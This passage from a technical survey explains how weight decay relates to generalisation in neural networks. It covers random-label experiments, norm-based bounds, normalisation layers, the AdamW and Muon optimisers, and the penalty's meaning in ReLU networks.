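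"Overfitting in Neural Nets: Backpropagation, Conjugate Gradient, and Early Stopping" (2000) uses weight size to explain why large networks can generalize well when training is stopped early. A network that starts with small weights can reach large ones only after many updates, so gradient descent reaches simple functions before complex ones. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles tested this by comparing an 800-unit NetTalk network, throughout its training, with the best networks of 10 to 400 units. The large network's predictions were at first most similar to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, and so on up. Stopping early therefore gave the large network roughly the function of a smaller one.

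Overfitting returned when they trained with conjugate gradient, a faster algorithm that they found typically produced larger weights. Gradient descent from a small start had kept the weights small without a penalty. Their results show that an explicit penalty is often unnecessary, but they still fit Bartlett's view that small weights are what matters.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks after replacing every label with a random one. The images carry no information about random labels, so a network can fit those labels only by memorising them. The table gives their results without random cropping of the images. The random-label runs had no weight decay.

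| network | test accuracy with weight decay | test accuracy without | training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 86.03% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 83.00% | 82.00% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 77.36% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| three hidden layers of 512 units | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% |
| one hidden layer of 512 units | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

On random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Weight decay changed test accuracy on the true labels by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in one case lowered it slightly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error.

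The results on their other dataset, ImageNet, support that conclusion less well. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the network was a larger Inception. With no other regularisation, weight decay raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 67.18%. Randomly altering the training images instead raised it to 72.95%. Even with neither, the network did far better than guessing.

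The random labels rule out any explanation that depends only on which functions a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d inputs. That is about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images, and the networks in the table had over a million. Bartlett's theorem does not cover their networks, because it requires units with bounded output and a ReLU's output can grow without limit.

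Weight size could still explain the difference between true and random labels. With weight decay, Inception and the plain networks still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, decay lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%. The AlexNet and ImageNet results suggest that memorising needs larger weights. The experiments only compared training with and without decay, so they do not show whether a larger λ would have prevented memorising while still allowing the network to learn the true labels.

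Zhang and colleagues also gave a direct example of larger weights with lower test error, using linear models that fit the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset exactly. The smallest weight vector had length 220 on raw pixels and 390 after a wavelet transform, but the transform halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. The problem Bishop raised about units affects this comparison, because the transform changes the scale of the inputs as well as their content.

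### Spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended the 1996 approach to deep ReLU networks with many classes. The margin is now the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. In place of A, the bound uses the product of the layer norms, which is the cap on slope derived earlier for deep networks, times a correction factor. For layers with weight matrices Wᵢ, the complexity is

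R = (Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖) · [Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖′ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

The double bars denote the spectral norm, the matrix norm used in that cap. The primed norm is the sum of the lengths of the rows of weights, with one row for each unit in the layer. Mᵢ is a reference matrix that the user fixes before training, often zero. If the n training inputs have length 1, the bound on the error rate is the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term that grows as R/(γ√n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

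The proof again replaces networks with a finite list, this time one layer at a time, and tracks how each layer's approximation error passes through the layers above. Each of those layers can multiply the error by at most its norm, which is how the product of norms arises.

Dividing by the margin γ is essential. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a bound using raw margins would therefore be invalid. R also grows tenfold, so the ratio R/γ stays the same.

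The three identity layers from earlier each have norm 1 and 100 rows of length 1, so with zero reference matrices R is 3^(3/2) × 100, or about 520. The network's margin on an input of length 1 is at most 1. With 50,000 examples, the added term is therefore at least 520/√50,000, or about 2.3, before logarithms and constants. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. If the reference matrices are identity matrices instead, R is 0 because the weights equal their references.

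Bartlett and colleagues used the bound mainly to compare networks. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of the layer norms followed the gap between test and training error closely, while the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Random labels gave clearly smaller normalised margins. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because the norms of the trained weights do differ between networks that learn and networks that memorise.

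"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) does not support the usual argument for weight decay. It reports that training the same network with several strengths of the squared-weight penalty did not noticeably change the normalised margins or the test error. The quantity in the paper's bound tracked the difficulty of the learning task, but the penalty had little effect on that quantity.

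### Norms as predictors across thousands of networks

Comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones is an easy test, since almost any sensible measure should separate the two. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues set a harder test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same low training error, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, learning rate and λ. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

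Each measure's score depends on how often, across all pairs of networks, the network with the higher value also had the larger gap between training and test accuracy. The score is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none, and 0 if it holds for half, as expected by chance.

| measure | all settings varied | only depth varied | only λ varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.07 |
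| size of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked about three quarters of the pairs wrongly. Depth explains much of this, because each extra layer adds a factor to the product, but the deeper networks in this study generalised better. The size of the weight vector ranked pairs barely better than chance. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, this is the same as Moody and Rögnvaldsson's local penalty of order 1. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error.

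The last column is the most relevant to weight decay. Ranking the networks by λ, on the assumption that more decay generalises better, scored 0.74, while ranking them by the size of their trained weights scored 0.12. A larger λ went with a smaller generalisation gap, but the size of the final weights does not account for it.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that average scores hide failures. They compared 24 measures of generalization on 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in a single setting, and scored each measure by its worst case. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting. Some bounds that multiply layer norms rose as the training set grew, mostly for small, shallow networks. Norm measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

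They also explained how a norm can predict error well without causing it. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 10 changes none of its predictions, so the error cannot depend on the norm. But when two classes lie far apart, prediction is easy, and the smallest weights that separate the classes with a margin of 1 are also small. A rule that finds those weights therefore produces a norm that reflects the data.

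### Norm-based bounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly strengthened the case against measures of weight size. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on images of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. On small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with gradient descent plus momentum and about 0.1 with the optimiser Adam. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought the path norm back above 100,000, yet the test error barely changed. Zhang and Louis accept that optimisers find different functions and that a good measure should reflect this, but they object to measures that change by factors of a million when test error does not.

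*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes norm-based bounds as vacuous for networks with more weights than examples, and sometimes negatively related to generalisation. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) say these bounds can be computed and need no special assumptions, but are vacuous. They instead train a simpler model with a tight bound, measure on unlabelled data how far its predictions differ from the network's, and add that difference to the bound. This method gives useful guarantees for networks as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without using weight size or any other measure of the networks' complexity.

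Researchers are still trying to improve norm-based measures. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses a path norm that accounts for the starting weights. On MNIST this norm stays much smaller than the standard measures as the network widens, but the result covers only shallow networks. For deep networks, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound exponentially tighter than those based on products of spectral norms. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes norm and margin measures in a benchmark on data unlike the training data.

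Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, take the view that knowing which functions a network can represent is often not enough to tell good solutions from bad ones. They analyse gradient descent on the regularised error and split the error on new data into three parts, which come from the data, from imperfect fitting, and from how much the learned function oscillates within small regions around the training points. Under their conditions, the bound on the oscillation can keep falling long after the network has fitted the data, provided training continues near the minimum. This would explain grokking, in which test performance improves suddenly after a long delay. The result again links weight decay to smoothness, but through the course of training rather than through capacity. It assumes squared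 error and infinitely differentiable units, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks.

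## Normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers: when the penalty acts on the step size, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015 most large networks have contained normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Rescaling the weights just before such a layer does not change the network's function, so shrinking them cannot make the function smoother. Weight decay still improves these networks, sometimes more than it improves networks without normalisation. Between 2017 and 2019 several groups traced most of the improvement to weight decay's effect on how much each training step changes the direction of the weights.

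### What normalisation computes

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. Training usually computes each gradient on a batch, a small random subset of the data. For each hidden unit, batch normalisation takes the weighted sums w·x of all the examples in the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies by a trainable number γ, the gain, and adds another trainable number β:

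γ(w·x − μ)/σ + β

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from a unit's weighted sums, divides by their standard deviation, and passes the result to the activation function. Suppose a unit's weighted sums on three examples are 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving every weight gives sums of 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and the normalised values stay the same.

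Layer normalisation, introduced in 2016, takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for a single example. Van Laarhoven notes in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) that the output of layer normalisation stays the same only if all the layer's weights are scaled by the same factor. Batch normalisation allows a different factor for each unit.

Weights with this property are scale-invariant. For any positive number c,

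E(cw) = E(w)

In practice software adds a tiny constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, so the property fails for extremely small weights.

### A regularised error with no minimum

Halving scale-invariant weights quarters their penalty without changing the data error, so the regularised error falls. Further halving keeps lowering it as w approaches 0, where the normalisation would divide zero by zero. The regularised error therefore has no minimum, and λ does not affect which function fits best. Van Laarhoven concluded that the penalty has "no regularizing effect" when combined with normalisation.

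In an unnormalised network, training settles where ∇E = −λw. Scale-invariant weights can never reach this balance, because changing the length of w does not affect E. The gradient is therefore always perpendicular to w and cannot cancel λw.

The cap on slope also fails, because it assumes that the weights multiply the signal directly. After batch normalisation the multiplier is γw/σ, and σ shrinks in proportion to w. If a unit has a single input x with standard deviation s over the batch, the weighted sum wx has standard deviation |w|s. The unit then receives γ(x − mean)/s + β, up to a sign, so shrinking w does not make it less steep. Its steepness depends on γ, but in a ReLU network the next normalisation layer removes the scale of γ too. A penalty can therefore restrain only the gains of the last layer.

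### How far each step turns the weights

Since only the direction of scale-invariant weights matters, all useful training consists of turning them. Differentiating E(cw) = E(w) with respect to w gives c∇E(cw) = ∇E(w), so weights twice as long have a gradient half as large. Write ‖w‖ for the length of the weight vector and g for the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. At any other length the gradient is g/‖w‖. A gradient step moves w by ηg/‖w‖ at right angles to itself, and so turns it by an angle of about

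(ηg/‖w‖)/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²)g

The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. Halving the weight vector w makes the next step rotate it four times as far. Van Laarhoven derived this by treating the length of w as constant during a step, and Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, proved it for small η without that assumption.

The length does change, though. Because the step is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem says that it adds η²g²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖². Without decay the weights can only grow, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Decay multiplies ‖w‖² by (1 − ηλ)², which removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Growth and decay balance when

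2ηλ‖w‖² = η²g²/‖w‖², or ‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

Putting this length into the formula for the angle makes g cancel:

angle per step = √(2ηλ)

For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common settings for image classifiers, each step turns the weights by 0.01 radian, or about 0.6 degrees. If g = 1, the weights settle at a length of 3.2. A quarter turn would take 157 steps if every step turned the same way. If the gradients are mostly noise, successive steps partly undo one another, and the direction takes roughly 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps to change substantially.

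*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) compares the balance between weight decay and gradient steps to a body in orbit. The inward pull of decay grows in proportion to ‖w‖, while the outward push of the gradient steps falls as 1/‖w‖³. Weights longer than the equilibrium length therefore shrink and shorter ones grow, so the starting length eventually stops mattering.

So λ works like a second learning rate. Multiplying either λ or η by four doubles the angle. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ), but its own formulas give √(ηλ).) The effect depends on the steps having a finite size, since the growth term contains η². Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, point out that with infinitely small steps, decay would change only how fast the weights' direction moves along its path, not the path itself.

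### Experiments on image classifiers

Van Laarhoven trained a network with four batch-normalised convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, over a grid of values of the learning rate η and the penalty strength λ. In runs that reached equilibrium, the length of the first layer's weights roughly followed the fourth-root formula. Test error was roughly constant across settings with the same predicted effective learning rate, and the best η was inversely proportional to λ. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect, except at values so large that the decay made up much of the step.

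Hoffer and colleagues tried to get the benefit of decay without using it. They trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with decay and recorded the length of each channel's weights (a channel is the convolutional counterpart of a hidden unit). They then trained without decay, scaling each channel's learning rate to match its effective rate in the recorded run. Test accuracy was similar to that of the run with decay throughout training. In another run, they held the learning rate η constant and reset each channel to its recorded length after every step. Where the usual schedule divides η by 10, they instead multiplied the length by √10, and accuracy was again similar. The method demonstrates the effect but can't replace decay, because it needs the lengths from a run with decay.

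The most detailed accuracy figures are in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (a different group from the one that ran the random-label experiments). These are some of their test accuracies under gradient descent with small batches:

| network | data | batch normalisation | without decay | with decay | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | no | 83.20% | 84.87% | 1.67 |
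| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | yes | 86.99% | 88.85% | 1.86 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10 | no | 85.47% | 86.63% | 1.16 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10 | yes | 86.13% | 90.65% | 4.52 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-100, altered images | yes | 73.61% | 77.73% | 4.12 |

For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, weight decay helped almost four times as much with batch normalisation as without it, though it should have helped less if it worked by restricting the function. The group then looked for the source of the gain using CIFAR-100. Every layer except the last had batch normalisation, so the penalty could restrict the function only through the last layer. Applying decay to that layer alone made no visible difference, while applying it to the others gave most of the improvement.

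The effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant between the scheduled learning-rate cuts with it. Zhang and colleagues also trained without decay while rescaling each layer's weights after every epoch to match their norm in the run with decay. This closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy, and adding decay on the last layer closed the rest. They attribute the better accuracy to the noise in small-batch gradients, which a higher effective rate amplifies. Earlier work had found that this noise acts as a regulariser.

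Li and Arora made the argument exact by showing that weight decay is equivalent to an increasing learning rate. Decay multiplies the weights by ρ = 1 − ηλ at each step. Since the effective rate is η/‖w‖², this affects later changes in the direction of the weights in the same way as dividing η by ρ². Training without decay while dividing η by ρ² at every step therefore gives the same sequence of functions. With momentum, a quadratic equation gives the growth factor. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the learning rate must rise by a factor of 1.481 every epoch, so after 80 epochs it exceeds four trillion.

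"An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning" (Li and Arora, 2019) replaced weight decay with a learning rate that grew exponentially, and tested this schedule on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer PreResNet. The last layer and the gains were frozen so that the trainable weights were scale-invariant. The weights grew exponentially, but the training curves and final accuracy were close to those of the ordinary run with decay. Small weights therefore cannot be the reason for the ordinary run's accuracy, since much larger weights did about as well.

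In one theoretical example, a single normalised layer must learn to classify points by the sign of their first coordinate, so its error rate is proportional to the angle between its weight vector w and the first axis. With normalisation alone, or weight decay alone, training can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. With both, the error keeps returning to a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, however large the batches. When the error is low, the gradients are small, so decay shrinks the weights. Smaller weights have larger gradients, and eventually one step turns w away from the axis again. Lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the problem.

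Decay changes the course of training in other networks as well. On a quadratic loss with second derivative h, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step if h exceeds 2/η. In practice, the largest second derivative of E with respect to the weights tends to rise to about this limit and hover there. This second derivative is unrelated to the curvature of the function the network computes. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained a fully connected ReLU network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.02, which gives a limit of 100. Since the penalty adds λ to the second derivative in every direction, a decay of 0.02 should lower the limit for E alone to 99.98, but they measured about 80. In convolutional networks, decay damped the oscillations around the limit without moving it much.

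### Which weights of a transformer are scale-invariant

In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the usual design normalises the input of each block, multiplies it by several matrices and adds the result to a running total that passes from block to block. Most matrices therefore have a normalisation layer before them but none directly after. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, call many of the matrices only approximately scale-invariant. Halving one group of weights while leaving the others alone has these effects:

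| weights | effect of halving them |
|---|---|
| query and key matrices, with normalised queries and keys | none |
| query and key matrices, without that normalisation | attention spreads more evenly over the text |
| matrices whose output joins the running total | the block counts for less beside the other blocks |
| embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) | the original words count for less beside the blocks |
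| output matrix | the predicted probabilities become less extreme |

A transformer compares vectors called queries and keys to decide which earlier words to draw on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the DeepSeek language model, describes normalising both, chiefly to stop the comparison scores from growing too large. The weight matrices that produce the queries and keys are exactly scale-invariant as long as the normalisation comes straight after them.

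When a matrix W follows a normalisation layer with gain γ, multiplying W by c leaves the function unchanged if γ is also divided by c. Two adjacent layers have the same rescaling symmetry. If training decays W but not γ, W can shrink while γ grows, so the penalty does not restrict the function. If it decays both, the penalty limits their product. The later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) decays the weights of its normalisation layers, but not its biases or scaling factors. The smoothness argument still partly applies to these weights and to the output matrix.

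### Adam and decoupled weight decay

Few people train language models with plain gradient descent. Adam, introduced in 2014, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates

w ← w − ηm/√v

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the penalty is part of the error, its gradient λw goes into m along with the data gradient, and Adam divides it by √v too. The weight then shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/√v per step. A weight with typical gradients of 10 shrinks at a rate of ηλ/10, and one with gradients of 0.1 at a rate of 10ηλ, a hundred times faster. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, if the data gradients averaged out to zero, 10,000 steps would take 1% off the first weight and 63% off the second.

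Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the decay out of the gradient. Their optimiser, AdamW, computes m and v from the data error alone and shrinks the weights separately:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v

Both weights in the example now lose about 10%. (The original paper shrinks weights by λ per step, while PyTorch and most later work use ηλ.) Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser rescales weights by different amounts, no coefficient makes the squared-weight penalty equivalent to decoupled decay.

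Equal shrinkage changes what training minimises. Adam with the penalty still aims at the minimum of the regularised error, because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not move the place where it is zero. AdamW comes to rest where m/√v = −λw. When noise dominates the gradients, √v is close to a constant s for each weight, its typical gradient size, and the condition becomes ∇E = −λsw. That is the minimum of

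E(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ²

Loshchilov and Hutter proved the equivalence for fixed s. A weight with gradients of 10 has a penalty coefficient a hundred times that of a weight with gradients of 0.1, although both weights shrink at the same rate.

Without noise, the ratio m/√v is close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient, so the gradient's part of the step keeps its full size until the error reaches its minimum. For the one-weight error E = 2(w − 3)² from the first section, the regularised error at λ = 1 has its minimum at w = 2.4, but AdamW stops at w = 1, where the decay λw balances the ratio. At λ = 0.1 the regularised error has its minimum at 2.93, and AdamW reaches 3. AdamW's decay limits the size of the weight to 1/λ and doesn't change the final weight if the minimum of the unregularised error is within that limit.

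To compare the two methods, Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths, with three learning-rate schedules. Decoupled decay gave better results under all three, and Adam with the penalty did no better at its best than Adam without one. They then trained a larger network of 25.6 million weights for 1,800 epochs, with 12 strengths of the penalty and 7 of the decoupled decay. On both CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, AdamW had a relative 15% lower test error than Adam with the penalty. It often had lower training error too, but it also did better on test images when the training errors were similar. For plain gradient descent, where the two methods differ only in how λ depends on the learning rate η, the main gain was being able to tune λ and η separately.

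Differences in how fast layers' weights turn plausibly explain the gap. For scale-invariant weights under Adam with the penalty, *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives an angle per step proportional to the cube root of (η²λ / gradient size), so a layer whose gradients are 1,000 times larger turns ten times more slowly. Under AdamW, the size of each update does not depend on the gradient's scale. At equilibrium, the update increases ‖w‖² by η²U² per step, where U is the length of m/√v, and decay reduces it by the same amount, 2ηλ‖w‖². The angle is then again √(2ηλ) before a correction for momentum, so every layer turns at about the same speed.

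Wen and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 1.2 billion weights twice, first with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, then with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, so that ηλ was the same. The training curves nearly coincided, but the query and key matrices had about twice the norm in the second run, as the formula ‖w‖ = U√(η/(2λ)) predicts. The derivation of the formula treats the gradients as pure noise, which they are not, so the agreement is better than one might expect.

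Decoupled decay does penalise slope with some optimisers. Zhang and colleagues observed that if an optimiser multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix C, decoupled decay acts approximately like a penalty on wᵀCw. K-FAC is an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the error. For one choice of its C, this penalty is equivalent, in a linear network, to the sum of the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which is close to Tikhonov's penalty with r = 1. Adam's C contains only gradient sizes, and the resulting penalty need not correspond to slope in this way.

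### Muon and the limit of 1/λ

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Muon takes the running average of the gradient matrix, keeps its directions and sets every singular value to 1. Liu and colleagues added decoupled decay in 2025 so that it could train large language models:

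W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO

Here O is the matrix with all its singular values set to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* uses Muon with weight decay for most of the model, and *MeqMuon* (2026) lists Moonlight and Kimi K2 among other language models that use Muon. Muon applies only to matrices, so training needs another optimiser, usually AdamW, for the remaining weights.

The decay puts a limit on every matrix, and the derivation takes one line. The norm of O, its largest singular value, is 1, so

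‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, it stays at most 1/λ after each step. If it starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. Chen, Li and Liu proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) that, under conditions on the learning rate and the noise, Muon with decay converges to a point that satisfies the conditions for a minimum of E subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ, rather than those for a minimum of the regularised error. Sfyraki and Wang reached the same limit another way, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains. The update moves W a fraction ηλ of the way towards −O/λ, a point on the boundary of the permitted region. This is the kind of step used in the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of minimising a function within a region.

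This norm appears in the Lipschitz constant of a deep network, so in a network without normalisation, Muon's decay would limit the slope directly. The limit is loose, however, because with λ = 0.1 each matrix may have a norm of up to 10, and ten layers may multiply the slope by up to ten billion. The versions of Muon used to train Moonlight and Kimi K2 multiply O by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix raises the limit at λ = 0.1 from 10 to 128.

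Training probably stays well below the limit most of the time. In Wen and colleagues' noise model, the typical singular value of a square matrix under the unscaled update would settle at √(η/(2λ)) if successive updates were unrelated, which is 0.22 for η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Momentum of 0.95 makes successive updates similar and could raise this value to about 1.4, still far below the limit of 10. The size of the weights is therefore set by the equilibrium between growth and decay, and the limit only bounds the worst case. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Muown* that without decay the largest singular value drifts upward under Muon, and they trace the drift to growth in the norms of the matrix rows.

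Since decay sets the turning angle, comparing two methods at the same λ may only compare two effective learning rates. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives this as the reason optimiser rankings can change with the decay convention. A recent example is Muon-SW, from *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which weakens the decay as the learning rate η falls from its peak η_max, so that each step removes a fraction λη²/η_max of the weights instead of λη. When *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) retuned both methods in 81 runs on small language models, Muon-SW kept about 10% of its advantage at 1.9 million active weights and 21% at 15 million. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), applying decay during only the first 320 updates lowered the final loss slightly, from 3.3460 to 3.3410.

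One can also drop the decay and set the angle directly. In 2017 Van Laarhoven suggested fixing the length of the weights, and Wen and colleagues do this for language models with a method called Hyperball. After each step it rescales every weight matrix to its starting length. It also gives every update a fixed length, so the learning rate is the turning angle. On models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more to match Muon with decay. Across a range of depths and widths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and by 2 to 4 with decay. They apply the method only to the attention and feed-forward matrices, and use ordinary Adam for embeddings and gains, whose size can affect the function.

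## What the penalty measures exactly in ReLU networks, 2014 to 2026

Normalisation layers break the link between the size of a weight and the function the network computes. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no normalisation, the link is exact, and between 2014 and 2021 several groups worked out which property of the function the squared-weight penalty measures. With one input, that property is close to the total amount by which the function's slope changes along the input axis. Keeping this total small makes the function smoother in one sense, but does not round off its corners.

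### One unit, one corner

A ReLU unit with one input adds u·max(0, vx + b) to the output. This term is flat on one side of x = −b/v and has slope uv on the other, so its graph has a single corner, where the slope changes by |uv|. For example, 8·max(0, 0.5x − 1) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 4.

By the rescaling symmetry, multiplying v and b by 4 and dividing u by 4 gives 2·max(0, 2x − 4), which is the same function. But ½(u² + v²) falls from 32.125 to 4. The inequality that capped the slope of tanh networks, ½(u² + v²) ≥ |uv|, shows that 4 is the lowest possible value, and any ReLU unit can reach its own lowest value by rescaling until |u| = |v|. At a minimum of the regularised error every unit must be balanced in this way, because otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without touching the data error. For the whole network the squared-weight penalty then equals

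λ Σⱼ |uⱼvⱼ|

which is λ times the sum of the corner sizes when no two units have corners in the same place.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this equivalence in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They had found that test error kept falling as they widened their networks, even beyond the width needed to fit the training data perfectly, and they were looking for something other than the number of units that limited the networks' complexity.

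With a penalty on squared weights, ridge regression multiplies each weight by h/(h + λ), which is never zero. A penalty on the absolute value |uv| falls at a constant rate as a corner shrinks, so minimizing the loss plus the penalty can remove weak corners altogether.

Bishop's problem, that a change in units of measurement can reverse the penalty's ranking of two functions, also disappears. Recording x in a different unit multiplies every product uv by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and a change in λ offsets the factor. Separate coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ for the two layers give √(λ₁λ₂)·Σ|uv|, the same penalty as a single coefficient √(λ₁λ₂) for both.

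These results hold only if the biases are not penalised. If the penalty includes b, the smallest penalty for a corner of size k at position t is λk√(1 + t²) instead of λk, so the penalty for a corner at x = 10 is about ten times that for a corner of the same size at x = 0.

### The theorem for one input

Many networks compute the same function, so the useful quantity is the smallest ½Σ(u² + v²) of any network, however wide, that computes f or comes arbitrarily close to it. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found a formula for this cost when f has one input and the biases are unpenalised:

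cost(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The first quantity is the total variation of the slope. For a function made of straight pieces, this is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the corners, and for a smooth function it is the integral of the absolute second derivative. The second quantity is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes far to the left and far to the right.

The cost cannot be lower than either quantity. A corner of size k needs units whose |uv| sum to at least k. Each unit has zero slope at one end of the axis and a slope of |uv| or −|uv| at the other, so the two end slopes of the whole function cannot add up to more than Σ|uv|.

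A penalty equal to the larger of the two is also enough. A unit active on either the right or the left of a corner can produce it, and the two choices differ only by a straight line, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Mixing the two kinds of unit therefore tilts the whole function without increasing the penalty, up to the most tilt the corners can supply. A function that needs more tilt requires extra units, and its end slopes then determine the penalty.

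Two examples show the formula at work:

- The line f(x) = x has no corners, and its end slopes are 1 and 1, so it costs 2. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) achieves this with four weights of size 1.
- The tent through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with its sides continuing downwards for ever, has slope 1 and then −1. Its total slope change is 2 and its end slopes cancel, so it also costs 2. The network 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) achieves this.

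The single hinge max(0, x) has a penalty of 1, half that of the straight line y = x. On a limited range of inputs the line also has a penalty of 1, because max(0, x + 10) − 10 equals x whenever x is above −10. The penalty still increases with slope when the function has no bend in the data range. A line with slope 3 has three times the penalty of a line with slope 1, which is why a very large λ flattens the function to a constant.

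The penalty also limits the function's steepest slope to half the sum of the two quantities in the formula. For the tent, that limit is 1, which equals its steepest slope.

### Parabolas and noise

A ReLU network can fit Moody and Rögnvaldsson's parabola with a small penalty, whereas a network of two tanh units needs enormous weights. The slope of x² goes from −2 to 2 between −1 and 1, so if the function continues in straight lines outside that range, its total change in slope, which determines the penalty, is 4. A network can spread this change over n evenly spaced corners, each changing the slope by 4/n. Its squared weights sum to 8 for every n, and the fit improves as n grows. Savarese and colleagues point out that the same is true of broad classes of smooth functions, for which a better approximation needs more units but no more total weight.

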